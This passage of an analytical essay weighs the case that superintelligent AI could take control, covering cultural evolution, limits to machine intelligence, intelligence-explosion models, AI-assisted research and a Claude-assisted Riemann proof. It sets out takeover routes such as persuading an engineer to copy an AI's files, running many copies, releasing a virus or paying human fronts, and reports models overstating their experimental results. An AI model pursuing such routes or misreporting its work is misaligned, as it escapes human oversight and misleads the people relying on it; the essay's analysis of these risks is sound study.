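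Henrich thinks this happened in Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from Australia between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians, 200 kilometres away, had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, nets and canoes of sewn bark. The Tasmanians' ancestors had been better equipped. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago, and none after about 3,500 years ago. Fish bones also disappear from the record, though Henrich mentions a rival theory that they came from seals' stomachs, in which case the Tasmanians may never have fished.

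Several researchers reject this explanation. Vaesen and three co-authors (2016) argue that models like Henrich's connect population size to culture only under implausible conditions, and that the models' predictions conflict with the archaeological evidence. Read (2017), in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill*, also denies that the Tasmanian data fit such models, and asks whether the technology was simply adequate. Henrich and a large group of colleagues objected to the 2016 critique. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) answered in *Reply to Henrich et al* that they had never denied that population size matters, only that it explains the changes archaeologists find.

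Outside Tasmania the evidence is mixed. Kline and Boyd, in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, found simpler tools on Pacific islands with fewer people. Two earlier studies of peoples on continents had found no such link, but they lacked data on contact between groups. In the laboratory experiments that Muthukrishna and Henrich review, groups built up more skill at complex tasks when each learner had more people to copy. But *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* cites research in which music and language don't clearly evolve faster in larger populations, and large groups sometimes innovate less than small ones. The Polar Inuit are good evidence that people know more together than they could invent alone, but it is much less certain that population size alone drives progress.

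### Cooperation, and the minds it needs

In *Why humans run the world*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari (2015) attributes human dominance mainly to cooperation. If he and a chimpanzee had to survive on an island, he would bet on the chimpanzee, but he thinks 1,000 humans would easily beat 1,000 chimpanzees. Bees cooperate in large numbers but can't change how they do it. Chimpanzees are more flexible, but cooperate only with individuals they know. He argues that humans can work with large numbers of strangers because they believe the same stories about gods, nations, human rights and money.

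Harari argues that only humans can do this because of imagination, which is a cognitive ability. The main reply to people who credit culture or cooperation instead of intelligence is that both depend on such abilities. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), argues that reasoning, cooperation and language evolved together because each made the others more useful. Someone who teaches a friend to fish keeps the skill and can get a favour in return. But trading favours with people outside the family requires a good memory for who did what and an ability to spot cheats.

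Pinker also explains why thinking lets humans win arms races with other species. Plants and animals can change their defences only over many generations, while humans can invent a new trap or poison within a lifetime. He describes Yanomamö hunters in South America, who inherited a method of smoking armadillos out of their burrows and listening at the ground for movement. Once, after several failed attempts, a hunter improvised by knotting the end of a vine and twirling it down the burrow so that his companions could hear where to dig.

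Chimpanzees don't acquire a culture like ours even after extensive contact with humans. Those tested by Herrmann and colleagues had grown up around human carers but still rarely copied a demonstration. Pinker observes that apes depend on human teachers for whatever language they learn, while humans can create words and grammar without an established language to learn from. Muthukrishna and Henrich concede part of this point, because in their simulations cumulative culture is more likely to start among ancestors who already learn well by themselves.

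Still, the ability behind culture may be faithful copying rather than the inventive reasoning that Yudkowsky has in mind. Boyd and colleagues describe experiments in which an adult opens a puzzle box using some pointless steps. Children copy all the steps, while chimpanzees mostly skip the pointless ones and so open the box more efficiently. But copying without understanding preserves practices that work for reasons nobody knows. Women in Fiji, for example, follow a taboo against eating certain toxic fish during pregnancy, though they give quite different explanations for it. *The origins of human cumulative culture* goes further and treats humans' advanced cognitive abilities as a result of selection for passing on culture, rather than as the original cause of culture.

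In *The human socio-cognitive niche and its evolutionary origins*, Whiten and Erdal call the explanation based on intelligence and technology "compelling, yet insufficient", and add cooperation, egalitarianism, mindreading, language and culture. This is probably roughly right. If brains and culture multiply each other's effects, we can't say which did more, just as we can't say whether a field's area is due more to its length or its width. But we can still ask what differs between two groups. Humans and chimpanzees differ in both brains and culture, while Franklin's men and the Netsilik differed only in culture.

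### Two hundred thousand years without cities

Humans have had brains of about the modern size for perhaps 200,000 years or more, but cities for only five or six thousand. Researchers have long debated part of this delay, the gap between the first anatomically modern humans and the first signs of modern behaviour. The philosopher Kim Sterelny discusses this gap in a 2011 paper listed on Inhabiting the Anthropocene's *From hominins to humans* page.

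The delay is hard to explain if individual intelligence put humans in charge, because people built no cities for the first 97 percent of the period. One answer is that skulls show a brain's size but not its wiring, so some crucial change may have come later. But people had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, and their descendants can learn algebra or fly aeroplanes as well as anyone else, so the necessary abilities were probably in place before the groups separated. This still leaves unexplained the roughly 40,000 years before the first cities.

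A better answer is that humans dominated other animals before they built cities. Pinker reports that prehistoric humans probably wiped out many large animals whenever they entered a new region. And 200,000 years is short by evolutionary standards, so Yudkowsky's point about speed can stand. But if the people who made spears had much the same brains as the people who built Moon rockets, the brain can't explain the difference between the two technologies.

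Culture explains the delay more easily. Small, scattered groups add to their knowledge slowly and often lose it, and each discovery makes others easier, so progress is very slow for a long time and then fast. But this explanation would fit almost any delay, whether 50,000 years or 500,000, because one could always say that it took that long to accumulate enough knowledge. Vaesen and colleagues dispute the one version that gives a definite reason, which is population size. Leiden University (2016), summarizing their work, concludes that nobody has a satisfying explanation of how complex culture arose.

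Harari's account has a similar difficulty. He describes the humans of 70,000 years ago as insignificant animals with less effect on the world than jellyfish. Even if people began telling shared stories soon afterwards, they lived without cities for more than 60,000 years. Thousands of strangers can't live together until somebody grows enough food for them, so cooperation on that scale partly resulted from earlier progress.

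### What this predicts for AI

Unlike early humans, today's AI systems can already absorb most of written culture, and their developers can run many copies of them. If individual brainpower gave humans far more power than other apes, a somewhat better mind could gain a similar advantage over its competitors. Machines should then keep improving after they have learned what people know, even in fields where data are scarce.

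*Limits to Learning*, an essay that applies Henrich's ideas to AI, leads to a different forecast, in which AI improves quickly while it catches up with what humans have already discovered, and more slowly once it has to make its own discoveries by trial and error. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero surpassed centuries of human experience at the board game Go within days, but it could practise against itself without limit. A machine couldn't practise taking over the world this way, so its first attempts would probably fail conspicuously. AI systems can also practise mathematics without limit, so their new proofs fit either forecast. Fields in which each experiment takes months would be a better test.

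Culture also includes unwritten knowledge. Franklin had a library on board, but it didn't contain the Netsilik knowledge and skills he needed. A machine that has read everything may likewise lack the unwritten skills used in a factory or laboratory until people teach it or it gets enough practice.

Computers are far better than humans at copying, which weakens the culture account's usual role as a reason to play down the danger from AI. An apprentice needs years to learn a skill and usually ends up worse than the master, while a developer can duplicate a trained system exactly. Exact copying reduces α to zero in Henrich's formula, so skill would grow in a group of any size. The closest parallel to the human species is therefore a large number of AI systems that pass on whatever any of them learns, rather than one superintelligence thinking alone.

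Because the same formula contains the logarithm of N, a thousand times as many learners adds only about 6.9 × β to each round of improvement. Identical copies of an AI system will also tend to try the same things and make the same mistakes, which makes β small. *Innovation-facilitating networks create inequality* cites models in which partly connected groups do much better on complex problems than fully connected ones. A developer might get more new ideas from a varied population of AI systems than from a million copies of the best one.

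According to Harari, a lone superintelligence would be like a lone human on an island, and its power would depend on how flexibly it could cooperate with other machines or with people. People already accept money from strangers, so a machine with a bank account could get their cooperation without first building a society or inventing its own stories.

The comparison with chimpanzees is weakest when it likens them to the humans who would face a more intelligent machine. Chimpanzees had no science, armies or governments when humans appeared, whereas these humans would have a whole civilization to draw on. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who regards groups of people working with computers and vast stores of knowledge as superhuman intelligences that already exist. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) adds that human thought is general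 enough to understand much about minds more capable than our own. That understanding would give people an advantage chimpanzees never had, but it might not be enough, since a chess player can understand how a program works and still lose every game to it.

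## How far above human intelligence machines could go

Premise 2 is that intelligence much higher than ours is possible and that people can build it. If human brains were close to the best that physics allows, machines might match people but could never surpass them by as much as people surpass chimpanzees. The two parts of the premise need separate evidence, because a mind can be possible in principle and still be too hard for anyone to build.

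### Why the brain is unlikely to be the best possible mind

Natural selection favours animals that leave more descendants, so greater intelligence spreads only when its benefits for reproduction outweigh its drawbacks. Gloor's essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk lists some of these drawbacks: brain tissue uses a lot of energy, which the animal has to get from food, and babies with much larger heads would have killed more of their mothers in childbirth. Evolution also changes an existing design one mutation at a time, so it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even if a very different one would work far better. Gloor thinks it would be a remarkable coincidence if this process had produced the most efficient possible mind.

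He also quotes Bostrom, who suspects that humans are "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization". Evolution is slow, so the first species clever enough to build a civilization would do so long before it could evolve much further. This fits the long delay before the first cities, since a species with more than the minimum ability would presumably have built them sooner. But if people first needed to accumulate enough culture, the delay shows little about their brains.

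Engineers have often beaten nature at a task. Soares, in his list for MIRI, says it would be as surprising for humans to be perfect reasoners as for aeroplanes to be unable to outfly birds. Gloor compares the peregrine falcon, which reaches 240 miles an hour, with rockets that reach 36,373. Rockets are faster because they don't use muscles or feathers, and computers likewise don't use living cells. These comparisons suggest that human intelligence is unlikely to be the highest possible, but they can't show how far machines could exceed it.

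Differences between people are more direct evidence. John von Neumann, whose brain was about normal size, founded game theory as a branch of mathematics, among many other achievements. So even human biology can produce better brains than the typical one.

Gloor describes another route in case nobody can design a better mind from scratch. Researchers could scan a human brain in enough detail to simulate its activity on a computer. They could then make a hundred copies of the simulated brains of the best scientists, run them faster than real time, and reset them to a rested state whenever they tired. This would require scanners and knowledge of neuroscience that nobody has yet. Still, anyone who thinks superintelligence is impossible has to explain why this route would fail too.

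### Neurons and chips

Some of the machines' advantages are easy to put in numbers:

| | Human brain | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | up to about 100 metres a second | about 100 million metres a second |
| Switching rate | at most a few hundred times a second | billions of times a second |
| Size | has to fit in a skull | can fill a warehouse |
| Items in working memory | about seven | grows with the hardware |
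| Copying | each person learns from the beginning | exact copies, including memories |

The figure for signals in computers comes from *On the spatiotemporal behavior in biology-mimicking computing systems* (2020), and the one for working memory comes from *Artificial Stupidity*. Signal speed matters partly because it limits size. A fast nerve signal takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain 15 centimetres wide. An electronic signal travels 150 kilometres in that time, so a computer as wide as a small country could, in principle, send signals across itself as quickly as a brain does.

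Human thought also looks slow. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that people take in and act on about 10 bits of information a second, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A fast typist writes 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which makes the typist's rate about 10 bits a second. A record holder who memorised a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds took in about 18 bits a second. Professional players of the video game StarCraft reach 10, and estimates for reading range from 28 to 45. The light-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second.

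*More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) points out that the estimate counts only what changes the outcome of a task, so pressing a key harder adds nothing. It therefore doesn't measure how much work the brain does between keystrokes. For example, a mathematician who decides after a year's thought that a conjecture is false has produced one bit by this count.

But the estimate does show how slowly people can absorb what others know. At 160 words a minute, the recommended pace for narration, a 100,000-word book takes more than ten hours to hear. Genewein and colleagues note that today's language models take in several books within seconds. Zheng and Meister's explanation, in Caltech's *Thinking slowly: the paradoxical slowness of human behavior*, is that our ancestors' world changed slowly enough for them to survive at this speed. If so, the speed of human thought reflects what survival required,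 not a physical limit.

Brains have some advantages over machines. *Brain activity and cognition* cites a measurement in blowflies, whose neurons use about 5 × 10^(−14) joules for each bit of visual information. This is roughly 17 million times the theoretical minimum, but much less than computers needed when that review appeared. Genewein and colleagues also mention an argument by the computer scientist Neil Lawrence that humans have to form deep, simple ideas because they can exchange so little information. A machine that can take in everything might need such ideas less and never learn to form them.

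Soares thinks physics would allow a simulated human brain to run thousands of times faster than a real one. At 1,000 times normal speed, a year of thinking would take less than nine hours. One objection is that scientists also have to wait for experiments, which could become the bottleneck. If experiments take up a tenth of a project's time and can't go any faster, even instant thinking makes the project only ten times as fast. Soares replies that researchers can speed up many experiments, and that a fast team would soon invent better tools. The gain would therefore vary by field, from huge in mathematics to much smaller in a study of how people age.

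### Two invented scales

To make room above the human level easier to picture, Gloor invents a scale of intelligence. In a footnote he gives a second one:

| | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Rat | 100 | 100 |
| Chimpanzee | 350 | 200 |
| "Village idiot" | 400 | 240 |
| Average human | 500 | 245 |
| Einstein | 750 | 253 |

The two scales give the same order but very different distances. A machine as far above Einstein as an average person is above a chimpanzee would score 900 on the first scale. Its lead over Einstein would be smaller than his lead over the average person, making it a slightly better Einstein. On the second scale it would score 298 and be something like a new species, with a lead over Einstein more than five times his lead over the average person.

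The choice of scale also changes how much warning people might expect. If AI climbed the first scale at a steady pace, getting from the village idiot to Einstein would take seven times as long as getting from the chimpanzee to the village idiot. On the second scale it would take only a third as long, so AI would overtake people soon after they began to take it seriously.

Gloor explains that the first scale gives more weight to what people can do with tools and a lifetime of learning, while the second gives more weight to inborn ways of thinking, which probably differ little among humans. Neither scale is a measurement, and anyone could change the distances without contradicting any fact about rats or Einstein. Readers who find one scale convincing are therefore mostly responding to the numbers Gloor chose.

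In a game, wins and losses give a real measure of skill. AlphaGo Zero kept improving at Go after it passed the human level, and it won 100 games to none against an earlier program that had defeated a world champion. At least in Go, the best humans were far below the highest level of play possible.

### Whether humans are already universal thinkers

The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can understand anything that any mind can understand. Like Hassabis, he starts from the idea that a computer able to run any program can compute anything computable, given enough time and memory. He thinks people's ability to explain the world has become similarly universal. In his view, machines could think faster and remember more, but no idea would be beyond us in the way that algebra is beyond chimpanzees.

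"Enough time" can be very long. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an estimate by Bostrom that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations a second. A person with a pencil could carry out the same operations, but at one a second, it would take about three billion years to reproduce one second of the brain's work. The person wouldn't need to understand the operations, just as a clerk can follow tax rules without knowing what they are for.

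Speed and memory matter more than Deutsch's argument suggests. People can use paper to get around working memory's limit of seven items, but paper helps them follow an idea more than it helps them find one. If a discovery depends on noticing how fifty things fit together, a person might be able to check it line by line but never have thought of it. It's also hard to see why so few people could have discovered quantum mechanics if everyone can explain everything. Some other ability must differ between people, and machines might have much more of it.

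Deutsch's view would still support Vinding's point that people have an advantage chimpanzees never had, because people could learn how a machine's inventions worked if someone explained them patiently. But this would take time, and a conflict might last only a few days.

### Chaos and hard problems

*Limits of the Technological Singularity* argues that the main purpose of thinking is to predict the future and plan for it, and that exponentially more thinking need not bring matching gains. In a chaotic system such as the weather, small errors grow exponentially. If the error in a forecast doubles every two days, instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only about twenty days, because the error grows about a thousandfold in that time. A superintelligence with the same instruments would face the same growth in errors.

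Computation has similar limits. If the only way to find the right setting for a row of on-off switches is to try every combination, each extra switch doubles the work. A computer a million times as fast can handle only about twenty more switches in the same time.

These limits are real, and Genewein and colleagues accept that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. But the same limits apply to humans, and their existence doesn't show that humans are close to reaching them. It is also often possible to work around them. An engineer who can't predict next month's storm can build a house that will survive it, and a delivery company needs only a fairly short route, not the shortest possible one. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, reviewed research on human expertise to see how much AI could improve on it. He concluded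 that, in practice, the limits of prediction don't greatly restrict what an AI could do, though he could not say how long AI would take to surpass the human level.

Some of the supposed limits are also only conjectures. Genewein and colleagues list candidate refutations of one, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, among recent results from AI systems. The hypothesis holds that any method for solving one basic kind of logic puzzle needs, in the worst case, time that grows exponentially with the size of the puzzle. If it is false, computer scientists have been overestimating how hard some problems are.

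### Whether improvement feeds on itself

Each increase in intelligence might also bring less benefit than the last. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) describes a future in which this happens, although he doesn't expect it. In that future, researchers have already made the easy discoveries, so an AI as intelligent as John von Neumann does less interesting work than he did. If results rise by one unit for every tenfold increase in thinking, a million such AIs achieve only six units more than a single one does. Companies stop building them because people are cheaper.

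His counterargument comes from evolution. If each gain in intelligence needed exponentially more effort, the step from Homo erectus to modern humans should have taken far longer than the step from the apelike Australopithecus to Homo erectus, but it didn't. This is some evidence against steep diminishing returns up to the human level, and weaker evidence about what happens beyond it. Selection for intelligence may also have become stronger along the way, which could explain the pace even if returns were diminishing.

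Diminishing returns matter most for the intelligence explosion that Good predicted. Yudkowsky says the explosion depends on how much further improvement each improvement makes possible, and he illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. Each splitting uranium atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. Physicists write k for the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. With a k of 1.0006, the neutron level in Fermi's reactor doubled every two minutes until he shut it down.

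The same arithmetic applies to an AI that improves itself. Suppose it starts with an ability of 100, in arbitrary units, and its first round of research adds 10. In one case each gain is half as large as the one before, and in the other it is one and a half times as large:

| After round | Each gain half the last | Each gain 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 115 | 125 |
| 3 | 117.5 | 147.5 |
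| 5 | 119.4 | 231.9 |
| 10 | 119.98 | 1,233 |

The first process never reaches 120, however long it continues. Nobody could tell the two apart after one round.

The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics that economists use for this question:

rate of improvement = c × A^r

A is the AI's ability, or in most recent models how efficiently it uses computing power, and c is a constant. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like compound interest. If r is between 0 and 1, ability keeps rising but by a shrinking percentage each year. If r is above 1, the percentage itself keeps rising, and on paper the curve reaches infinity by a definite date. With a fixed stock of computers, and AI doing all the research, these models give:

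r = 1 + λ − β

λ (lambda) shows how much extra researchers help. It is usually below 1 because they duplicate one another's work. β (beta) shows how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, r is 1.25 and growth accelerates. If the two values change places, r is 0.75 and growth slows. The whole dispute about an explosion of this kind comes down to whether λ is larger than β.

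Ord adds that each round of improvement takes time. In an example he takes from the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, AI researchers double the speed of computers, and so also their own speed. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year and the third six months, and the speed would become infinite after four years. But making new chips takes time. If no round can take less than three months, growth settles at four doublings a year, or sixteenfold annual growth, which would still be extraordinarily fast, but the speed would never become infinite. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that power supplies, cooling systems and data centres also take time to build, so shortages may hold back deployment well before any fundamental limit on computing matters.

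The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that accelerating growth could last. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he argues that good ideas get harder to find. For example, doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that a single slow step can hold up the whole process, that chips are approaching physical limits, and that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in fields such as chess and weather forecasting.

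The chip example is good evidence that β is large in that industry. It doesn't settle the matter, because chipmakers had to hire and train each new researcher, while a more efficient AI can run more copies of itself on the same computers. The chess point, like Gloor's numbers, depends on the choice of scale. Every 400 rating points multiply a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad is still right that anyone predicting runaway growth has to show that it would continue through many rounds, and nobody has shown this so far.

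Premise 2 doesn't depend on an explosion. Genewein and colleagues assume that the cost of a given AI task will fall by three quarters every year, which they consider conservative. A job that costs a billion dollars today would then cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years, even if the models never became smarter. They think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level, at least counting what many AI systems can do together. An explosion would mainly affect how soon machines got far ahead and how much time people had to react.

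### AI systems in AI research

Developers already use AI to improve AI, and several reports from autumn 2026 measure how well this works.

- OpenAI, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), estimated that its agents completed 46 percent of the research tasks that staff gave them and that would take a person two to four hours. The figure was 23 percent in March. Agents succeeded 79 percent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of the time at writing the code that serves models to users.
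- Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute.
- Jaffe and Sherburn, in *TasteVal* (October 2026), tested the ability to choose good experiments. They gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to 24 human experts and to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, while a fixed coding agent carried out the experiments. Compared with the best human attempt at each task, Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient in its use of computing power. This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025.
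- Epoch AI, a research group, asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 only 2 percent, after thousands of dollars of experiments. Both models overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew of the method.

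These findings are compatible because they concern different parts of the work. An AI can choose its next experiment better than an expert and still fail to invent a new method, which may take a long series of good choices and an idea that nobody has suggested. Google DeepMind's finding is to be expected if humans remain the bottleneck, since writing code faster helps little while people have to guide most changes. OpenAI's figure probably overstates how good its agents are at research in general, because staff choose which tasks to hand over and are likely to pick those they expect an agent to manage.

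In October, Google DeepMind credited its newest model's unusually high score to more computing power and investment. But in late November, The News International reported an interview in which Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, November 2026). The role of self-improvement at the lab may have changed within weeks, or he may have meant something broader than a measurable speed-up.

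Together, the reports show AI doing a large and fast-growing share of AI research, but none shows that each improvement now leads to a larger one. The models did badly on Epoch AI's test, which is the most relevant here because an intelligence explosion would need a steady supply of new methods. TasteVal is the best reason to think they might soon do better.

### What the Riemann hypothesis shows

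In MIRI's *The Power of Intelligence*, Yudkowsky named a proof of the Riemann hypothesis among the things that intelligence might produce. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann proposed that all the zeros of the zeta function, the points where it equals zero, lie on one line, apart from a set that mathematicians already understood. The zeros are closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread among the whole numbers.

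On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he and the company's model Claude had found. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that the work took about six weeks. The proof consists of some 17 million lines of Lean, and specialists confirmed it the next day by running it through several independent checking programs. Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge* (2026) describes the hypothesis as the latest of hundreds of long-standing open problems that people have solved with AI since September.

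Alpöge chose the general direction, starting from an older argument by Sergei Stepanov that proves a similar statement in a simpler setting by using zeros that repeat many times. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of this repetition, so Claude suggested imitating it with a long chain of transformations, about a thousand for a sum of length one million. In a letter that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge says that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

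Generations of the best mathematicians had failed to find a proof in 167 years, so even the combined ability of the whole profession was well below what is possible in mathematics. The result also surprised people, who are evidently poor judges of what machines cannot yet do. According to Mowshowitz, forecasters as recently as July had expected a proof in the 2040s, and a week before it appeared they still expected it in about 2035. Five weeks before the announcement, the mathematician Terence Tao thought a proof needed something beyond current AI and suggested perhaps 2050.

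The size of the gap is harder to judge, because Claude had learned from what human mathematicians had written and one of them guided it. Alessandro Maria Masullo, who worked without AI, has a draft of more than 900 pages toward the same result, though he says it is far from ready. If he succeeds, humans were closer to a proof than we would guess from how long it took to find one.

The proof also tests Deutsch's view. The Fields medallist James Maynard says no human fully understands it yet, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), and Alpöge doesn't claim to follow every argument. Reading it at one line a second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. Mathematicians are now trying to shorten it. If they succeed, Deutsch can say that the machine merely found the proof first, but people would still have learned it from the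 machine.

Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that AI may be close to superintelligence, or it may be superb at mathematics and code but still struggle to plan a wedding. Yudkowsky expects the methods to work for anything a computer can test conclusively, including improvements to AI itself. Developers can measure whether a new training method works, but each test can take days and a lot of computing power. That may be why models that excel at proofs did poorly on Epoch AI's task.

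Yudkowsky's list from 2007 also included a unified theory of physics and cures for obesity, cancer and ageing. The proof was the only item anyone could complete by thought alone. Even a very fast mind would have to wait to see whether a cure for ageing made people live longer.

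## Whether greater intelligence brings control of the world

The claim Soares was least certain of was premise 3, that those with much higher intelligence will control the future. In his list for MIRI, he imagines a machine that collects stamps. At first it would probably earn money to buy stamps, because that is the easiest way to get them. If it later gained a large enough lead in technology, it might turn any matter it could reach, including people, into stamps.

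Bostrom calls such a lead a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one large enough for a single actor to dominate all others. Soares adds that the machine's operators might hold this advantage instead of the machine. Premise 3 would still be roughly right in that case, but a few humans would be in control.

### How thinking could turn into power

A machine that starts with nothing but its mind could gain power through inventions, money, persuasion or numbers.

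Soares relies mostly on inventions, since a machine that did science better than people could soon have technology nobody else had. But Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, warns against comparing the machine with a single scientist. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with von Neumann's help, so an AI somewhat cleverer than one person shouldn't be able to build better weapons than a hundred thousand people can. Grace allows an exception for problems that depend on the best individual. If several mathematicians can solve problems of difficulty 9 and none can solve a 10, the first AI to solve a 10 can do something no human can, even if it is only slightly better than the best mathematician. Proving the Riemann hypothesis may be such a problem, but building a weapon takes the work of many people as well as a good idea.

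An AI can make money quickly. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, one developer's AI turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a market where people bet on future events. He doesn't expect to repeat this. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the AI has already taken the easy money on Kalshi, and rivals with similar systems now compete for what is left. The winnings also belong to the developer, not to the AI. Grace thinks this may well be the usual arrangement, which would make it much harder for AI systems to build up power by working.

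Persuasion matters because a machine without hands needs people to act for it. Persuading just one engineer who can copy its files to another computer might be enough.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that machines could defeat humanity through numbers alone, without being smarter than people. Training a model takes far more computing than running one copy of it, so the computers that trained it can then run many copies. If each copy needs 10^14 operations a second to think at human speed, it uses about 3 × 10^21 operations a year. A training run of 10^30 operations would therefore take as much computing as running about 300 million copies, close to the population of the United States, for a year without sleep.

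The number of copies depends heavily on how much computation training took. If training took only 10^26 operations and each copy needed as much computation to run as before, there would be about 30,000 copies, comparable to the workforce of a large company rather than the population of a large country. To take control, the copies would also have to work together against people, and their owners would have to leave them running.

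### What conquerors had besides better weapons

Soares points out that the side with better technology often wins human conflicts, and the usual example is the Spanish conquest of Mexico. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and two years later he held the capital of an empire of millions of people.

Cortés's men had steel, horses and guns, but the Aztecs still drove them out of the capital in 1520 with heavy losses. Smallpox then killed a large part of the city's population, including the new emperor. When the Spaniards came back, they brought tens of thousands of local allies, many of them from Tlaxcala, a state long at war with the Aztecs. Francisco Pizarro was also lucky in his timing. He had 168 men when he captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa in 1532, just after a civil war had split the empire.

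Disease can't explain every such case. In 2020, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the development of AI, compared the two Spaniards with the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515. People in those ports had guns and had long lived with the same diseases as Europeans. Albuquerque had better ships, and he too found local allies. But he gained control only of ports and sea routes, and didn't conquer the countries behind them.

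In tropical Africa, malaria and yellow fever killed so many Europeans that, despite having better weapons, they held little more than coastal forts and trading posts for about four centuries.

A small force with a modest lead in technology can sometimes win control of far more people than it could beat in open battle, if its opponents are divided or sick. Humanity's numbers may therefore not protect it from a machine. Countries and companies compete with one another, and some might help a machine for their own reasons, as Tlaxcala helped Cortés. A machine that released an engineered virus would also be immune to it.

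The Spanish conquests are evidence about technology, not intelligence. The Spaniards weren't more intelligent than the Aztecs, but they had ships, steel and knowledge that other people had accumulated over centuries. Anyone who cites the conquests to argue that a more intelligent machine would take control still has to show that it would get better technology than everyone else.

Even a large lead in weapons may not be enough to control the world. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949, but it did not take over the world or stop the Soviet Union from building a bomb. It had few bombs at first, the Soviet army was strong in Europe, and Americans had just fought a long war. A machine might be less restrained by moral concerns, but it would still need enough weapons and enough time before others caught up.

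### Planning years ahead

In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people at engineering, hacking and parts of science. They doubt that it will have much advantage in the kind of thinking leaders do.

They distinguish short-term from long-term goals. Others can judge a bridge design or a computer program straight away, but no one can be sure that a company's strategy for the next decade was good until the decade is over. Small errors grow in the meantime, as they do in weather forecasts, so beyond a certain point even the best model does no better than a simple rule of thumb, and extra intelligence helps very little.

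For this reason, Barak and Edelman think the question is whether a machine with long-term goals could beat people who have powerful AI tools for short-term work, not whether it could beat unaided humans. They compare two companies that both have AI engineers, one run by a human and the other by an AI. They expect the second company to gain little from its AI chief executive. Its board would also have to accept strategies that nobody could explain, like a chess program's queen sacrifice that can be justified only by searching millions of replies.

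Barak and Edelman add that long-term planners are hard to train. Suppose a system gets a reward only if it completes a task, and each step has a 10 percent chance of ruining the task. The system would complete a 10-step task about 35 percent of the time but a 50-step task only 0.5 percent of the time, so on the longer task it would rarely have a success to learn from. When Barak and Edelman wrote, this kind of training had worked mainly in games. Developers have since used it to produce agents that can translate an enormous program over many days. But developers can test the translated program as soon as it is finished, so this is still short-term work by Barak and Edelman's definition.

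One reader replied beneath the essay that a machine needs only one long-range plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. The best reply argued that chaos doesn't prevent anyone from accumulating resources and technology, which have both grown for centuries without levelling off. Nobody can predict share prices ten years ahead, but a person who saves money and makes useful friends will probably be better placed by then, whatever happens to share prices.

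Barak told the same reader that computer attackers and defenders would both have AI tools, and that he expected their present contest to continue without necessarily favouring either side. He also said people would accept an AI as leader only if it were better by a huge margin. The reader replied that the AI could pay a human to act as its front. A third reader thought an AI with no advantage at long plans would choose a short one, such as breaking into as many computers as possible.

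Barak and Edelman are probably right that no mind could plan every step of a ten-year takeover. They have less reason to assume that humans working with AI tools will keep contributing something. In the 1990s and 2000s, people working with chess programs consistently beat programs playing alone. Barak and Edelman mention in a footnote that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero appeared, presumably because the humans would now be unnecessary. They would reply that companies and countries are much less predictable than chess.

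### Whether power goes to the cleverest people

Barak and Edelman also look at who leads companies and countries today. They use the scores of Swedish men on an army entrance test, which Dal Bó and colleagues had matched with later careers:

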